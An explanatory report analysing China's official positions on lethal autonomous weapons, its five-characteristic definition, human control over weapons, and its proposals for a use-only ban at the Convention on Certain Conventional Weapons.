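# China's official positions on military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

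## The documents, the treaty forum and the terms of the debate

China's government has set out its official position on military artificial intelligence since 2016, mostly in papers that its diplomats submit to United Nations meetings, and more recently in statements by Xi Jinping at meetings with US presidents. The position mainly concerns autonomous weapons. Once a person switches on such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. China wants people to keep control of weapons, supports a legal ban on a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons, and wants humans rather than AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Analysts doubt how far these positions restrain what China's armed forces build. The answer depends partly on what sort of document each text is, who issued it, and how the treaty body that received most of them works.

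### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

That body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five attached protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States join the protocols separately. In July 2023, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 states in the convention but only 109 in the laser protocol and 97 in the one on leftover explosives. China belongs to all five protocols, as its *Working paper* (2025) to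 the CCW's annual meeting points out.

Any party to the CCW may propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing protocols do not cover, and a treaty rule on autonomous weapons would be added this way. The usual precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon. It prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers, but not building them. China has twice named it as a model.

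The CCW calls the weapons under discussion lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but states disagree on exactly what the term covers. A workable description, from the Turkish broadcaster A News, is a system that selects and engages targets using sensor data and preset target characteristics, so its operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. This description excludes drones that a pilot steers and fires remotely. A weapon can also be autonomous without using AI.

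The parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on these weapons at their review conference in December 2016, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records, and it first met in 2017. "Experts" is slightly misleading, because every party to the CCW is a member. Other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. The group cannot make law. It agreed ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Its mandate for 2024 and 2025, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

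Both the group and the convention decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against. In November, the CCW's parties considered the same question in Geneva at the review conference they hold every five years. More than 95 countries supported a treaty, by the campaigners' count, but the conference produced no mandate to negotiate one. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the parties did agree that the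 GGE should spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form in 2028.

Critics have little patience left for the consensus rule at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a deputy director at Human Rights Watch (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress. The argument for the rule is that the states most reluctant to accept limits are also among those building the weapons, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that have none. China's 2025 paper called the CCW the most appropriate place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. But consensus also lets a government endorse a ban in Geneva while expecting another government to block it, so an endorsement alone does not show whether the government would still support the ban if the others stopped opposing it.

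### The Chinese texts and their standing

These are the main statements, in order of date:

- December 2016: China's *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), with support for a binding protocol on the use of LAWS.
- April 2018: a position paper for the GGE, with five characteristics that mark out a LAWS, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes.
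- December 2021: a position paper on regulating military applications of AI, China (2021), with a requirement of human control over weapon systems.
- August 2022: China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), with a division of autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones.
- November 2024: an understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, in Lima, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, reported in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.
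- November 2025: China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that takes in AI along with outer space and cyberspace.
- May 2026: remarks by Meng Xiangqing, head of China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence forum in Singapore, that the final decision over weapons must rest with humans, in Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*.
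- November 2026: Xi's call to Donald Trump, in Shenzhen, to keep AI under human control, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

China also gave the CCW a position paper on the ethics of AI in November 2022, which concerns AI in general more than weapons.

"Position paper" and "working paper" are two names for much the same thing, a document in which a government tells other governments what it thinks and what it would like them all to accept. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists China's 2018 position paper among the group's working papers, beside those of the United States, Russia and Poland. The 2021 paper is addressed to other governments. Most of its demands open with "countries need to", and it contains no instruction to a Chinese commander and no penalty for ignoring it.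 AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, files the 2016 and 2021 papers as "enacted" by China's central government, but neither is Chinese law or a military order. Such papers do not automatically count in international law either. Lewis (2020), in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views*, gathered hundreds of government statements on the subject at Harvard Law School and cautioned that including a statement did not imply that it had any bearing on law that binds the state in question.

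A white paper is broader and carries more domestic weight, since the State Council, China's cabinet, issues it through its information office as a full account of policy. It is not itself law, and the 2025 white paper puts China's laws and regulations on nonproliferation in an annex.

The public learns of understandings between leaders mainly through readouts, in which each government publishes its own summary, and through officials' later remarks. In 2024 the Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording on nuclear weapons. The accounts of Shenzhen match less closely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep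 AI under human control. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) prints both accounts. Bessent's describes an agreement about military action, while Xinhua's reports a statement by Xi about AI in general and mentions no agreement.

The Foreign Ministry and its ambassador for disarmament affairs handle China's CCW papers. Li Song, then the ambassador, addressed the meeting when China submitted the ethics paper, Xinhua (2022) reported. The ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, warned in 2018 that there might be "daylight" between what the diplomats were doing on autonomous weapons and the military's own approach.

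A position paper is good evidence of what China will accept or refuse in Geneva, but much weaker evidence of what a PLA operator must do before a weapon fires. Better evidence of that would be a Central Military Commission regulation, an operational order or a training manual. Xi's own statements fall between a position paper and these documents. He heads the commission, which commands the forces, but a summary of his conversation with a foreign president is not an order to them.

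The papers still have some force. Other delegations can quote them back to China, and a government that has asked for human control in writing for years has something to lose by openly fielding weapons without it. But Chinese diplomats are precise about what binds China. In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries cited a voluntary code of conduct when they criticised China's notification of a missile test. The disarmament ambassador Li Chijiang replied that China had not joined the code and so was not bound by it, as Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) reported. China could say something similar about its own AI proposals until a treaty contains them.

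### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Much of the argument in Geneva is about whether it is enough, and three of its duties come up constantly.

Distinction means telling combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects. A soldier may fire at an enemy armoured car but not at the school bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, so a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as striking a bridge at three in the morning instead of at rush hour if waiting makes little military difference.

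Recognising the armoured car is largely a problem of sensors and software, and machines may become good at it. Weighing the sniper against the residents requires a judgement about how much harm a given gain is worth, and better sensors do not provide that judgement. China's delegation separated the two tasks in roughly this way in 2016. It called the ability of LAWS to distinguish "doubtful", declared them simply incapable of proportionate decisions, and added that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their use.

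China's 2022 working paper has a different emphasis. It describes a class of weapons that may have "a high degree of autonomy" and still comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, provided they stay under human control. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, since in the 2022 paper a human remains available to make the judgement that the machine cannot. But compliance then depends heavily on what that human does.

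Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties, including China, to review new weapons for legality. Gerald Mako complains in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that China reveals very little about how it carries out these reviews, though he finds the other major powers not much better. China argued in 2016 that national reviews could not settle the matter, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding, and it gave this as a reason for new treaty law.

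### Approval, supervision and absence

A drone that hunts armoured vehicles could operate under three levels of human control. In the first, it finds a vehicle, sends an image to its operator and waits for her to approve the attack. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". In the second, the drone reports the vehicle and attacks after ten seconds unless she stops it, which puts her "on the loop". In the third, the radio link is off and the drone attacks whatever matches its target description. The human is then "out of the loop", because the last human decision was the launch. The aircraft and warhead could be identical in all three cases, which is one reason it is hard to establish from the outside how autonomous a weapon is.

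The categories are also less distinct in practice. Ten seconds to veto an attack may be enough for an operator supervising one vehicle but useless for one supervising forty. Approval can also become a formality if the operator sees only what the software shows her and has got used to pressing yes. "Human control" could describe the first configuration or the second, and a broad reading might include the third on the ground that a person chose to launch. Mako reads China's position as closer to supervision than to approval of every attack. Kania had the impression in 2018 that the PLA was fairly comfortable with supervision too, though it cared a good deal about keeping its weapons controllable.

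Many states and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to try to rule out looser readings of human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, urged governments to submit draft text setting out the principles of meaningful human control. Mako explains it as a requirement that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, especially choosing and attacking a target. Governments have not agreed on what counts as sufficient, but the phrase excludes cases where an operator presses a button without knowing what will happen.

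China's principal papers do not support Mako's further claim that China itself holds LAWS to the standard of meaningful human control. In 2016 China rejected that phrase, listing it with "human judgement" among "vague concepts" that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. In 2021 and 2022 it wrote of "human control" without "meaningful". China's complaint about the drafting is fair, though "human control" alone is hardly more precise. China also said in 2016 that definition and scope had to come before everything else, and in April 2018 it proposed its own definition.

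## How China defines a lethal autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018 and spent its first two days on "characterisation", an attempt to settle which weapons it was discussing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) puts attendance at 84 countries. They agreed on very little. According to the GGE's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), some delegations wanted to exclude existing weapons, while others thought the weapons in question already existed. Some considered lethality essential, and others wanted to examine the word further. Delegations also discussed whether it mattered that an operator could abort the weapon's mission (the "stop button") and whether a weapon had to be able to learn. The general feeling was that all these questions could wait.

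China's position paper for the session took a side on three of these questions. It defined a LAWS as a weapon that is lethal, cannot be stopped once started and learns. Its definition also required that the weapon operate without people and attack indiscriminately.

### The five characteristics

Kania quotes most of China's list word for word. In substance it runs:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill. A camera drone fails this test, and so does a jammer that only blocks radio signals.
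- Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". A drone that flies itself to a target and then waits for approval to fire does not qualify, because a person intervenes near the end.
- Impossibility for termination: once someone has started the device, nobody has any way to terminate it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
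- Evolution: the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

A weapon meets China's definition of a LAWS only if it is lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and evolving. Within days, Kania wrote that a weapon able to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones would not technically be a LAWS, and neither would one with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. Each added condition usually narrows the category and never widens it. It also gives designers another way to keep a weapon outside the definition, and some of these ways are easy, such as adding an off switch.

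The autonomy test is hard to apply because "absence of human intervention" could mean either that nobody intervened or that nobody could have. A drone that an operator could have called back but didn't would be autonomous on that flight under the first reading but not the second. The second reading also makes the separate test on termination nearly redundant, since nobody can stop a weapon that nobody can influence. The start of the task is also unclear. Someone always decides to launch, so if "the entire process" includes the launch, no weapon can meet the test. China presumably does not mean this, since its 2022 working paper describes autonomous weapons as carrying out missions "assigned by human beings", so the task seems to start after the assignment.

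Evolution is vaguer still. A drone that updates its map of a valley as it flies has learned from its environment, but few people would say that it had evolved. The test also depends on whose expectations count. If a weapon's behaviour changes in the field as its engineers predicted, it presumably does not count as evolving, although the change may astonish the soldiers using it. One reader of the online forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* asked what the requirement would mean for AI agents that keep notes in an external memory or learn a task from a few examples. China partly acknowledged the vagueness in 2022, when it invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for both autonomy and evolution.

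The rest of the 2018 paper was cautious. Kania noticed that China did not repeat its 2016 support for a binding protocol, and that it warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. A few days later, its delegation still called for a ban, but only on use. In the paper, China also urged all countries to refrain in particular from "any indiscriminate use against civilians", which is hard to reconcile with its definition. Under that definition, a LAWS kills regardless of its target, so any use among civilians would be indiscriminate. This may only be loose drafting, or the diplomats may have had a wider class of weapons in mind when they wrote about the dangers than when they wrote the definition.

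### Five weapons and the five tests

The table below applies the tests to five weapons. The classifications are the author's, not China's, and they depend on the following assumptions about each weapon. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires the homing missile at it, and cannot call the missile off. The loitering munition circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signals match a stored list, and it has no abort link. The drones in the swarm find and attack military vehicles without human approval, but their commander can recall them. The mine is moored and explodes when a hull touches it. The last weapon, which is hypothetical, retrains itself in the field and has no channel through which anyone could stop it.

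| Weapon | Lethal? | Autonomous throughout? | Impossible to stop? | Indiscriminate? | Evolving? | LAWS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Yes | No: the pilot chose the target | Yes | No: it pursues one aircraft | No | No |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it attacks only radars on its list | No: the list does not change | No |
| Drone swarm with an abort command | Yes | Arguable: nobody approves the attacks, but the commander can intervene | No | No: it looks for military vehicles | No | No |
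| Naval contact mine | Yes | Yes, unless a mine is merely "automatic" | Yes | Yes: any hull sets it off | No | No |
| Self-learning weapon that nobody can stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it attacks | Yes | Only if it also kills regardless of target |

Among real weapons, the mine comes closest to meeting China's definition. It meets four of the five criteria but is too simple to meet the other, the ability to learn, which was presumably included to cover the most advanced machines.

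The more troubling case is a self-learning weapon that changes its behaviour in ways its makers did not foresee and that nobody can switch off, but that has so far attacked only tanks. Most people who worry about autonomous weapons would want it banned first. Under China's definition it is not a LAWS, because it does not kill regardless of target. It would become one only after it started attacking everything, or after somebody showed that it was going to, and a ban would then come late.

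The loitering munition selects its targets but does not assess their surroundings, so it will dive on a listed radar whether the radar is in an empty field or on the roof of a block of flats. Under the law of armed conflict, it can apply the principle of distinction crudely but cannot apply proportionality. China's wording is "conditions, scenarios *and* targets", which seems to count a weapon as indiscriminate only if it disregards all three. If the wording had been "or", the loitering munition would have met this criterion too, and only the criterion on evolution would have kept it outside the definition.

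The tests on indiscriminate effects and on evolution therefore account for most of the exclusions. Dropping the evolution test would make the mine a LAWS, and dropping the test on indiscriminate effects would do the same for the self-learning weapon, whatever it attacks. Dropping both would also bring in the loitering munition, leaving only the missile and the swarm outside the definition. The definition would then cover any lethal weapon that acts without people and that people cannot stop, which is much closer to what "killer robot" suggests to most people.

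### Definitions based on selecting and attacking targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses a much broader definition of an autonomous weapon. Its *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), the Chinese version of a paper on its views for a CCW meeting, applies the term to any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, while attacking ranges from neutralising a target to destroying it. This definition covers some weapons already in service, which the ICRC considered an advantage because governments could examine real weapons, decide which were legally and ethically acceptable, and use those judgements to identify which new developments should concern them.

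The US definition has the same core. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The drone swarm with an abort command is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition but not a LAWS under China's. It is probably the most important of the five cases, since militaries have good reason to keep the ability to recall an expensive swarm. The US definition classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if a person picked the target and the crew fire it in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only that target. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, while UNODA's *What are LAWS?* lists them among the most common weapons with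 autonomous functions.

The United States also objected in 2017 to the sort of definition that China was about to propose. It argued that the GGE did not need a working definition and should not draft one "with a view toward describing weapons that should be banned", because the discussion would then become a negotiation over what to include. It also opposed any test based on how sophisticated the machine is. It pointed out that the law does not distinguish between rockets that burn solid fuel and rockets that burn liquid fuel, and argued that legal rules should likewise depend on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not on which kind of machine learning runs it. This argument suited a government that rejected a ban, but it does count against the evolution test, which makes a weapon's legal category depend on how its software learns.

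Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft paper, call definitions like the ICRC's and the American one the "standard" view and narrower ones the "demanding" view. They object to any definition that requires a weapon to learn while in operation, because such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the tests that armed forces must carry out before fielding it. Adopting such a definition would therefore prejudge whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give adaptation more weight. They compared official definitions from states and international organisations and identified the capacity to adapt as one of four key aspects of these weapons. But a definition can treat adaptation as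 important without requiring it of every autonomous weapon.

Lundgren and Wood also argue that a definition should not guarantee that the thing it defines does not exist. They make this criticism of Britain, but it fits China well. The British defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the wording. China's five tests have much the same effect as the earlier British definition. The standard view, by contrast, is too broad. Lundgren and Wood note that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, some of which have been around for decades, and that on a literal reading it even covers combat dogs.

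Russia (2018) took an approach at the same April session that was closer to China's in effect but not in method. Its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system covers unmanned equipment that performs military tasks, even under remote control. It excludes munitions, which would rule out homing missiles and loitering munitions, and it separately excludes mines. In the GGE, Russia wanted to go further and confine the discussion to future weapons with "advanced" AI. It did not want existing highly automated systems classed as LAWS, and it opposed discussing drones under that heading. It rejected a test based on identifying and attacking targets because such a test would include weapons that armies already had. Russia argued that the machines often did these jobs better than people and that the officer who ordered their use would remain responsible.

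China and Russia both exclude today's weapons from the category of lethal autonomous weapons. Russia states this outright, while China sets conditions that existing weapons happen not to meet. China's method is more useful to other governments because they can check a particular weapon against the list of conditions. But Russia also said that a definition must not divide weapons into "bad" and "good" ones, and four years later China proposed a division that looks a lot like this.

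Kania found that the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes between targets does not kill regardless of them, so any weapon that fully meets this definition falls outside the diplomats' definition of a LAWS. The dictionary predates most of modern machine learning and is weak evidence of current thinking, but a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has a comparable definition. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* defines intelligent weapons by their ability to recognise, track and attack targets with some autonomy, and adds that humans should stay able to intervene when that autonomy is high. A weapon built to that description would fall outside China's definition of a LAWS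 on two counts, because it can recognise targets and humans can intervene.

Meanwhile, the GGE has moved towards the positions of the ICRC and the United States. In November 2024 it reached provisional consensus on a characterisation of LAWS, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. This characterisation centres on a system's ability to identify or select targets. Lundgren and Wood report that the group settled on a definition in 2026, under which a LAWS can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator. (They find this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.) The definition includes lethality and a version of autonomy from China's five characteristics, but omits the tests on termination, indiscriminate effects and evolution.

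Because the group needs consensus, China must at least have chosen not to block this wording. The concession looks smaller than it would have in 2018, because China had already changed the purpose of the five characteristics.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In its 2022 working paper, China still called the definition of LAWS "the key" to any practical control measure. But it applied the five characteristics to a smaller category, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states would prohibit. They would regulate the "acceptable" ones. China said this classification would not hinder further discussion of the definition. China can therefore accept a broad description of the weapons under discussion without accepting a broad ban.

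China's argument for distinguishing between types of autonomous weapons starts from what it calls the killing chain, the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that ends in an attack. China argues that a weapon may be autonomous at some of these stages and not at others, and that autonomy at one stage does not necessarily make the weapon's effects indiscriminate. It therefore argues that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to peaceful technology. China also asked the GGE to separate remote-controlled weapons from automatic and autonomous ones, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people.

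Most of this is sensible, but China is inconsistent about where the killing chain begins. It says that autonomy outside the chain raises no humanitarian concerns and gives reconnaissance drones as an example, yet its own description of the chain starts with observation. A drone that searches a town by itself and passes coordinates to an artillery battery is carrying out that first step, and its mistakes can kill people just as the gun crew's can.

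The traits of unacceptable weapons repeat those China listed in 2018 nearly word for word. China sets a different kind of condition for acceptable weapons, which must stay under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict, and be usable in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way. People must also be able to suspend them at any time, which China had already required in 2021. China also wants systematic training for developers and operators, and human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle. Each country would choose how to put this into practice, "based on their own national situation". Russia had asked for the same discretion over forms of control in 2018.

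It is unclear whether China's list of five characteristics is open or closed. In one paragraph, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should include, but are "not limited to", the five. In the next, it condemns weapons with "all of the five characteristics" and proposes that states work towards a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems".

On a generous reading, any weapon with all five traits is unacceptable, but other weapons might be too, for reasons that states have yet to agree on. The five traits would then describe the clearest cases, and the ban could be extended to others.

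The other reading is stricter and grammatically at least as natural. If a weapon's characteristics include but are not limited to these five, then it has all five and possibly others. A weapon would need all five to qualify, and states could narrow the ban further by adding a sixth condition. The Tsinghua scholars seem to read the paper this way, since they write that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. Their glossary is not a government document, but they worked from the Chinese text. The phrase also appears in the unofficial English translation that China (2022) produced in July, some weeks before the UN issued its version, so it is unlikely to be a UN editor's mistake.

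Gerald Mako, in his essay for the Lieber Institute, reads the definition as requiring all five traits, though he doesn't discuss the other phrase. He finds the same threshold in what China told the GGE through 2025. The paragraph proposing a prohibition in 2022 supports his reading, because it suggests banning only weapons with all five traits. China's wording could still allow a weapon with fewer traits to count as unacceptable. A delegation in Geneva could test this by asking China to name an unacceptable weapon that has only four.

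Some weapons fall into neither class. The radar-hunting munition with no abort link is not unacceptable, since it is neither indiscriminate nor evolving, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The self-learning weapon that has so far attacked only tanks also falls into neither class. China proposes to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but it does not explain what should happen to the rest. Mako assumes that they are allowed as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. One could equally argue that a weapon that fails the conditions for being acceptable is, in ordinary English, unacceptable. The ban would then be much wider, covering every lethal autonomous weapon that people cannot suspend. Little in China's record suggests that it intends this, but other governments are free to hold it to the conditions it set.

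### Whether such a ban would catch anything

Critics have said since 2018 that the definition is too narrow to matter. Kania thought that banning weapons with these characteristics could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising the development of everything else. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) argue in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* that China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow view of what it would cover, and they describe the threshold as extremely high. Mako calls the position "undeniably comfortable". A commenter on the forum post doubted that the law would apply to anything anybody would have tried to make, short of a superintelligence.

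The legal criticism is that the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon that kills regardless of its target is unlawful even without a new treaty. The military criticism is that hardly any commander would want such a weapon, because it would be as dangerous to the soldiers who launched it as to the enemy, and they could not call it back. Kania similarly thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous killer robots on a battlefield, because it has a culture of centralised command and is reluctant to trust even human subordinates with much freedom.

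Both halves of the argument are mostly right. The military half has exceptions, because armies sometimes want to make a place deadly to anyone who enters it, as with a minefield. A weapon that closed a strait to all shipping and learned to evade minesweepers could be useful and might meet all five tests. The legal half is a little weaker than it sounds, since governments often specifically ban something that general law arguably already forbids, to settle whether it is legal. This ban would not settle that, because a government accused of breaking it could still dispute whether its weapon was indiscriminate, as it can now, and could also dispute whether the weapon was evolving.

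Kania worried that a narrow ban would legitimise every weapon outside it. That worry needs some qualification after China's 2022 paper, which requires the remaining weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict. Governments can still use the paper to justify deciding for themselves whether their weapons comply. Mako stresses that a weapon well short of the five characteristics can still fail to protect civilians, especially in cluttered surroundings where its behaviour is hard to predict, and that it is then hard to say which commander is accountable.

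One reply to the critics is that the 2018 list was preliminary. This was a good reply at the time, because the GGE was in its second year, there was no agreed definition, and the session's summary recorded that agreement on every characteristic was not essential at the outset. It is a weak reply now, because China repeated the five traits almost unchanged in 2022 and, by Mako's account, kept to the same threshold through 2025. The request for better criteria on autonomy and evolution does leave room for revision, but sharper criteria would only make the tests easier to apply, and a weapon would still have to pass all of them.

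A better argument for the narrow definition is that it leaves out defensive weapons that many countries already rely on. At the April 2018 session, delegations heard about a system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It has to react faster than a person could approve each shot, so it is highly automated, but an operator oversees it and can intervene. A definition based only on selecting and engaging targets would cover many such systems, and few governments would sign a ban that forbade them.

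But protecting an air-defence gun does not require five tests. An operator can switch the gun off, so the termination test alone excludes it. It also fires at incoming shells rather than at whatever moves, which also excludes it. States could instead exempt such weapons by name, using the distinctions China recommended to the GGE between offensive and defensive weapons and between equipment and people. The need to protect defensive systems justifies some limit on the ban, but it does not explain why a treaty should cover only weapons that evolve.

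*China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces a passage in which Chinese delegates gave Qiao-Franco and Bode another answer. The delegates did not regard the definition as narrow. They said that technology was advancing quickly and that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon become a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may well be right about the technology, but their forecast supports only part of the definition. Weapons without human oversight would meet the autonomy test and perhaps the termination test. The forecast gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such weapons to kill indiscriminately, and the ban does not cover them unless they are built that way.

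In reply, China itself relies on the precedent of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. A pre-emptive ban can cover a category that contains no existing weapons, because its purpose is to keep such weapons from being built. The laser protocol was also narrow. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies went on using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

This is the strongest of the replies, and it defeats the simple complaint that the weapons do not exist yet. The comparison is less helpful to China on the question of who would want the weapon. Blinding an enemy's gunners is cruel but useful, so states gave up a military advantage when they renounced it, whereas a state that renounces weapons with all five of China's characteristics gives up very little that a competent general staff would have ordered. The blinding laser protocol also has only one test, whether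 the designers meant the laser to blind, and does not require that the laser be impossible to stop or behave in ways its makers did not expect.

A closer parallel to the laser protocol would be a ban on lethal weapons that act without people and that nobody can stop, whether or not they are indiscriminate or able to learn. It would cover the self-learning weapon from the start, and the loitering munition in the table until it had an abort link. It would not cover the air-defence gun or the swarm that its commander can recall. The naval mine would need an exemption or a remote switch. China has already said that people can suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time, so it would find it hard to object to such a ban on principle.

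## What China has proposed to ban, and how it has voted

A ban has to specify which weapons it covers and which acts it forbids, which can be any combination of firing, building, storing and selling them. China's five characteristics define a very narrow category of weapons, and China has also asked for a narrow list of forbidden acts. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October 2026 to call for negotiations, China abstained.

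### The protocol of 2016 and the statement of April 2018

In a December 2016 paper, China supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the one on blinding lasers. The comparison with lasers suggests a prohibition, but the wording would also fit a protocol that let states use the weapons under certain conditions, as the CCW's protocol on mines does. The paper also described LAWS as especially suited to dangerous missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, and asked states to be cautious in using them until they had found a solution. A government that wanted to ban the weapons altogether would probably have left out the remark about dangerous missions and asked for more than caution.

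On 13 April 2018, the last day of that month's GGE session, China's delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", as quoted by Kania. China's position paper for the session had not proposed a protocol, and Kania, writing for Lawfare, saw an "apparent preference for optionality" in this sequence.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of governments that wanted a ban. The list grew to 26 that week, as Austria, Colombia and Djibouti joined too. The campaigners then asked the delegation what it meant, and it replied that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. China stayed on the list with an asterisk, the only country to have one. (On the day of the statement, the Chinese air force also publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms.)

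Even with that qualification, China went further in supporting new law than the other large military powers. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States all explicitly rejected negotiating new law at that session, leaving China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council in favour. The campaign's list of opponents in May 2018 also included Germany, Belgium, Sweden and Australia. By contrast, a group of African states wanted a binding instrument "at the earliest" and a ban on any autonomous weapon outside human control.

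### What a use-only ban leaves lawful

Under a use-only ban, a state could design, test and manufacture autonomous weapons, train crews and station the weapons along a border. It would break the law only by using one in an attack. Selling them might also be lawful. The blinding laser protocol, which China named as its model, bans transfers as well as use, so a ban on use alone would be weaker. It is unclear whether China intended to leave transfers out, since its delegation mentioned only development and production when it explained what the ban would not cover.

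The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a famous precedent for banning only the use of a weapon. It prohibited using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or keeping them. Several major powers later built enormous stockpiles, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind if another state used such weapons first. Italy had joined the protocol but still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, though probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the protocol. States did not agree to ban the production and possession of chemical weapons worldwide until the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993.

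A use-only ban on autonomous weapons might fail in a crisis. Suppose two rivals have accepted such a ban, and each has a large stock of drones that can attack without human approval. Each side knows the other could switch its drones to that mode in minutes and would then react faster than any human staff, so both have a reason to switch first. The treaty has allowed everything up to this point, and it now has to restrain two governments that each believe they may be about to lose a war.

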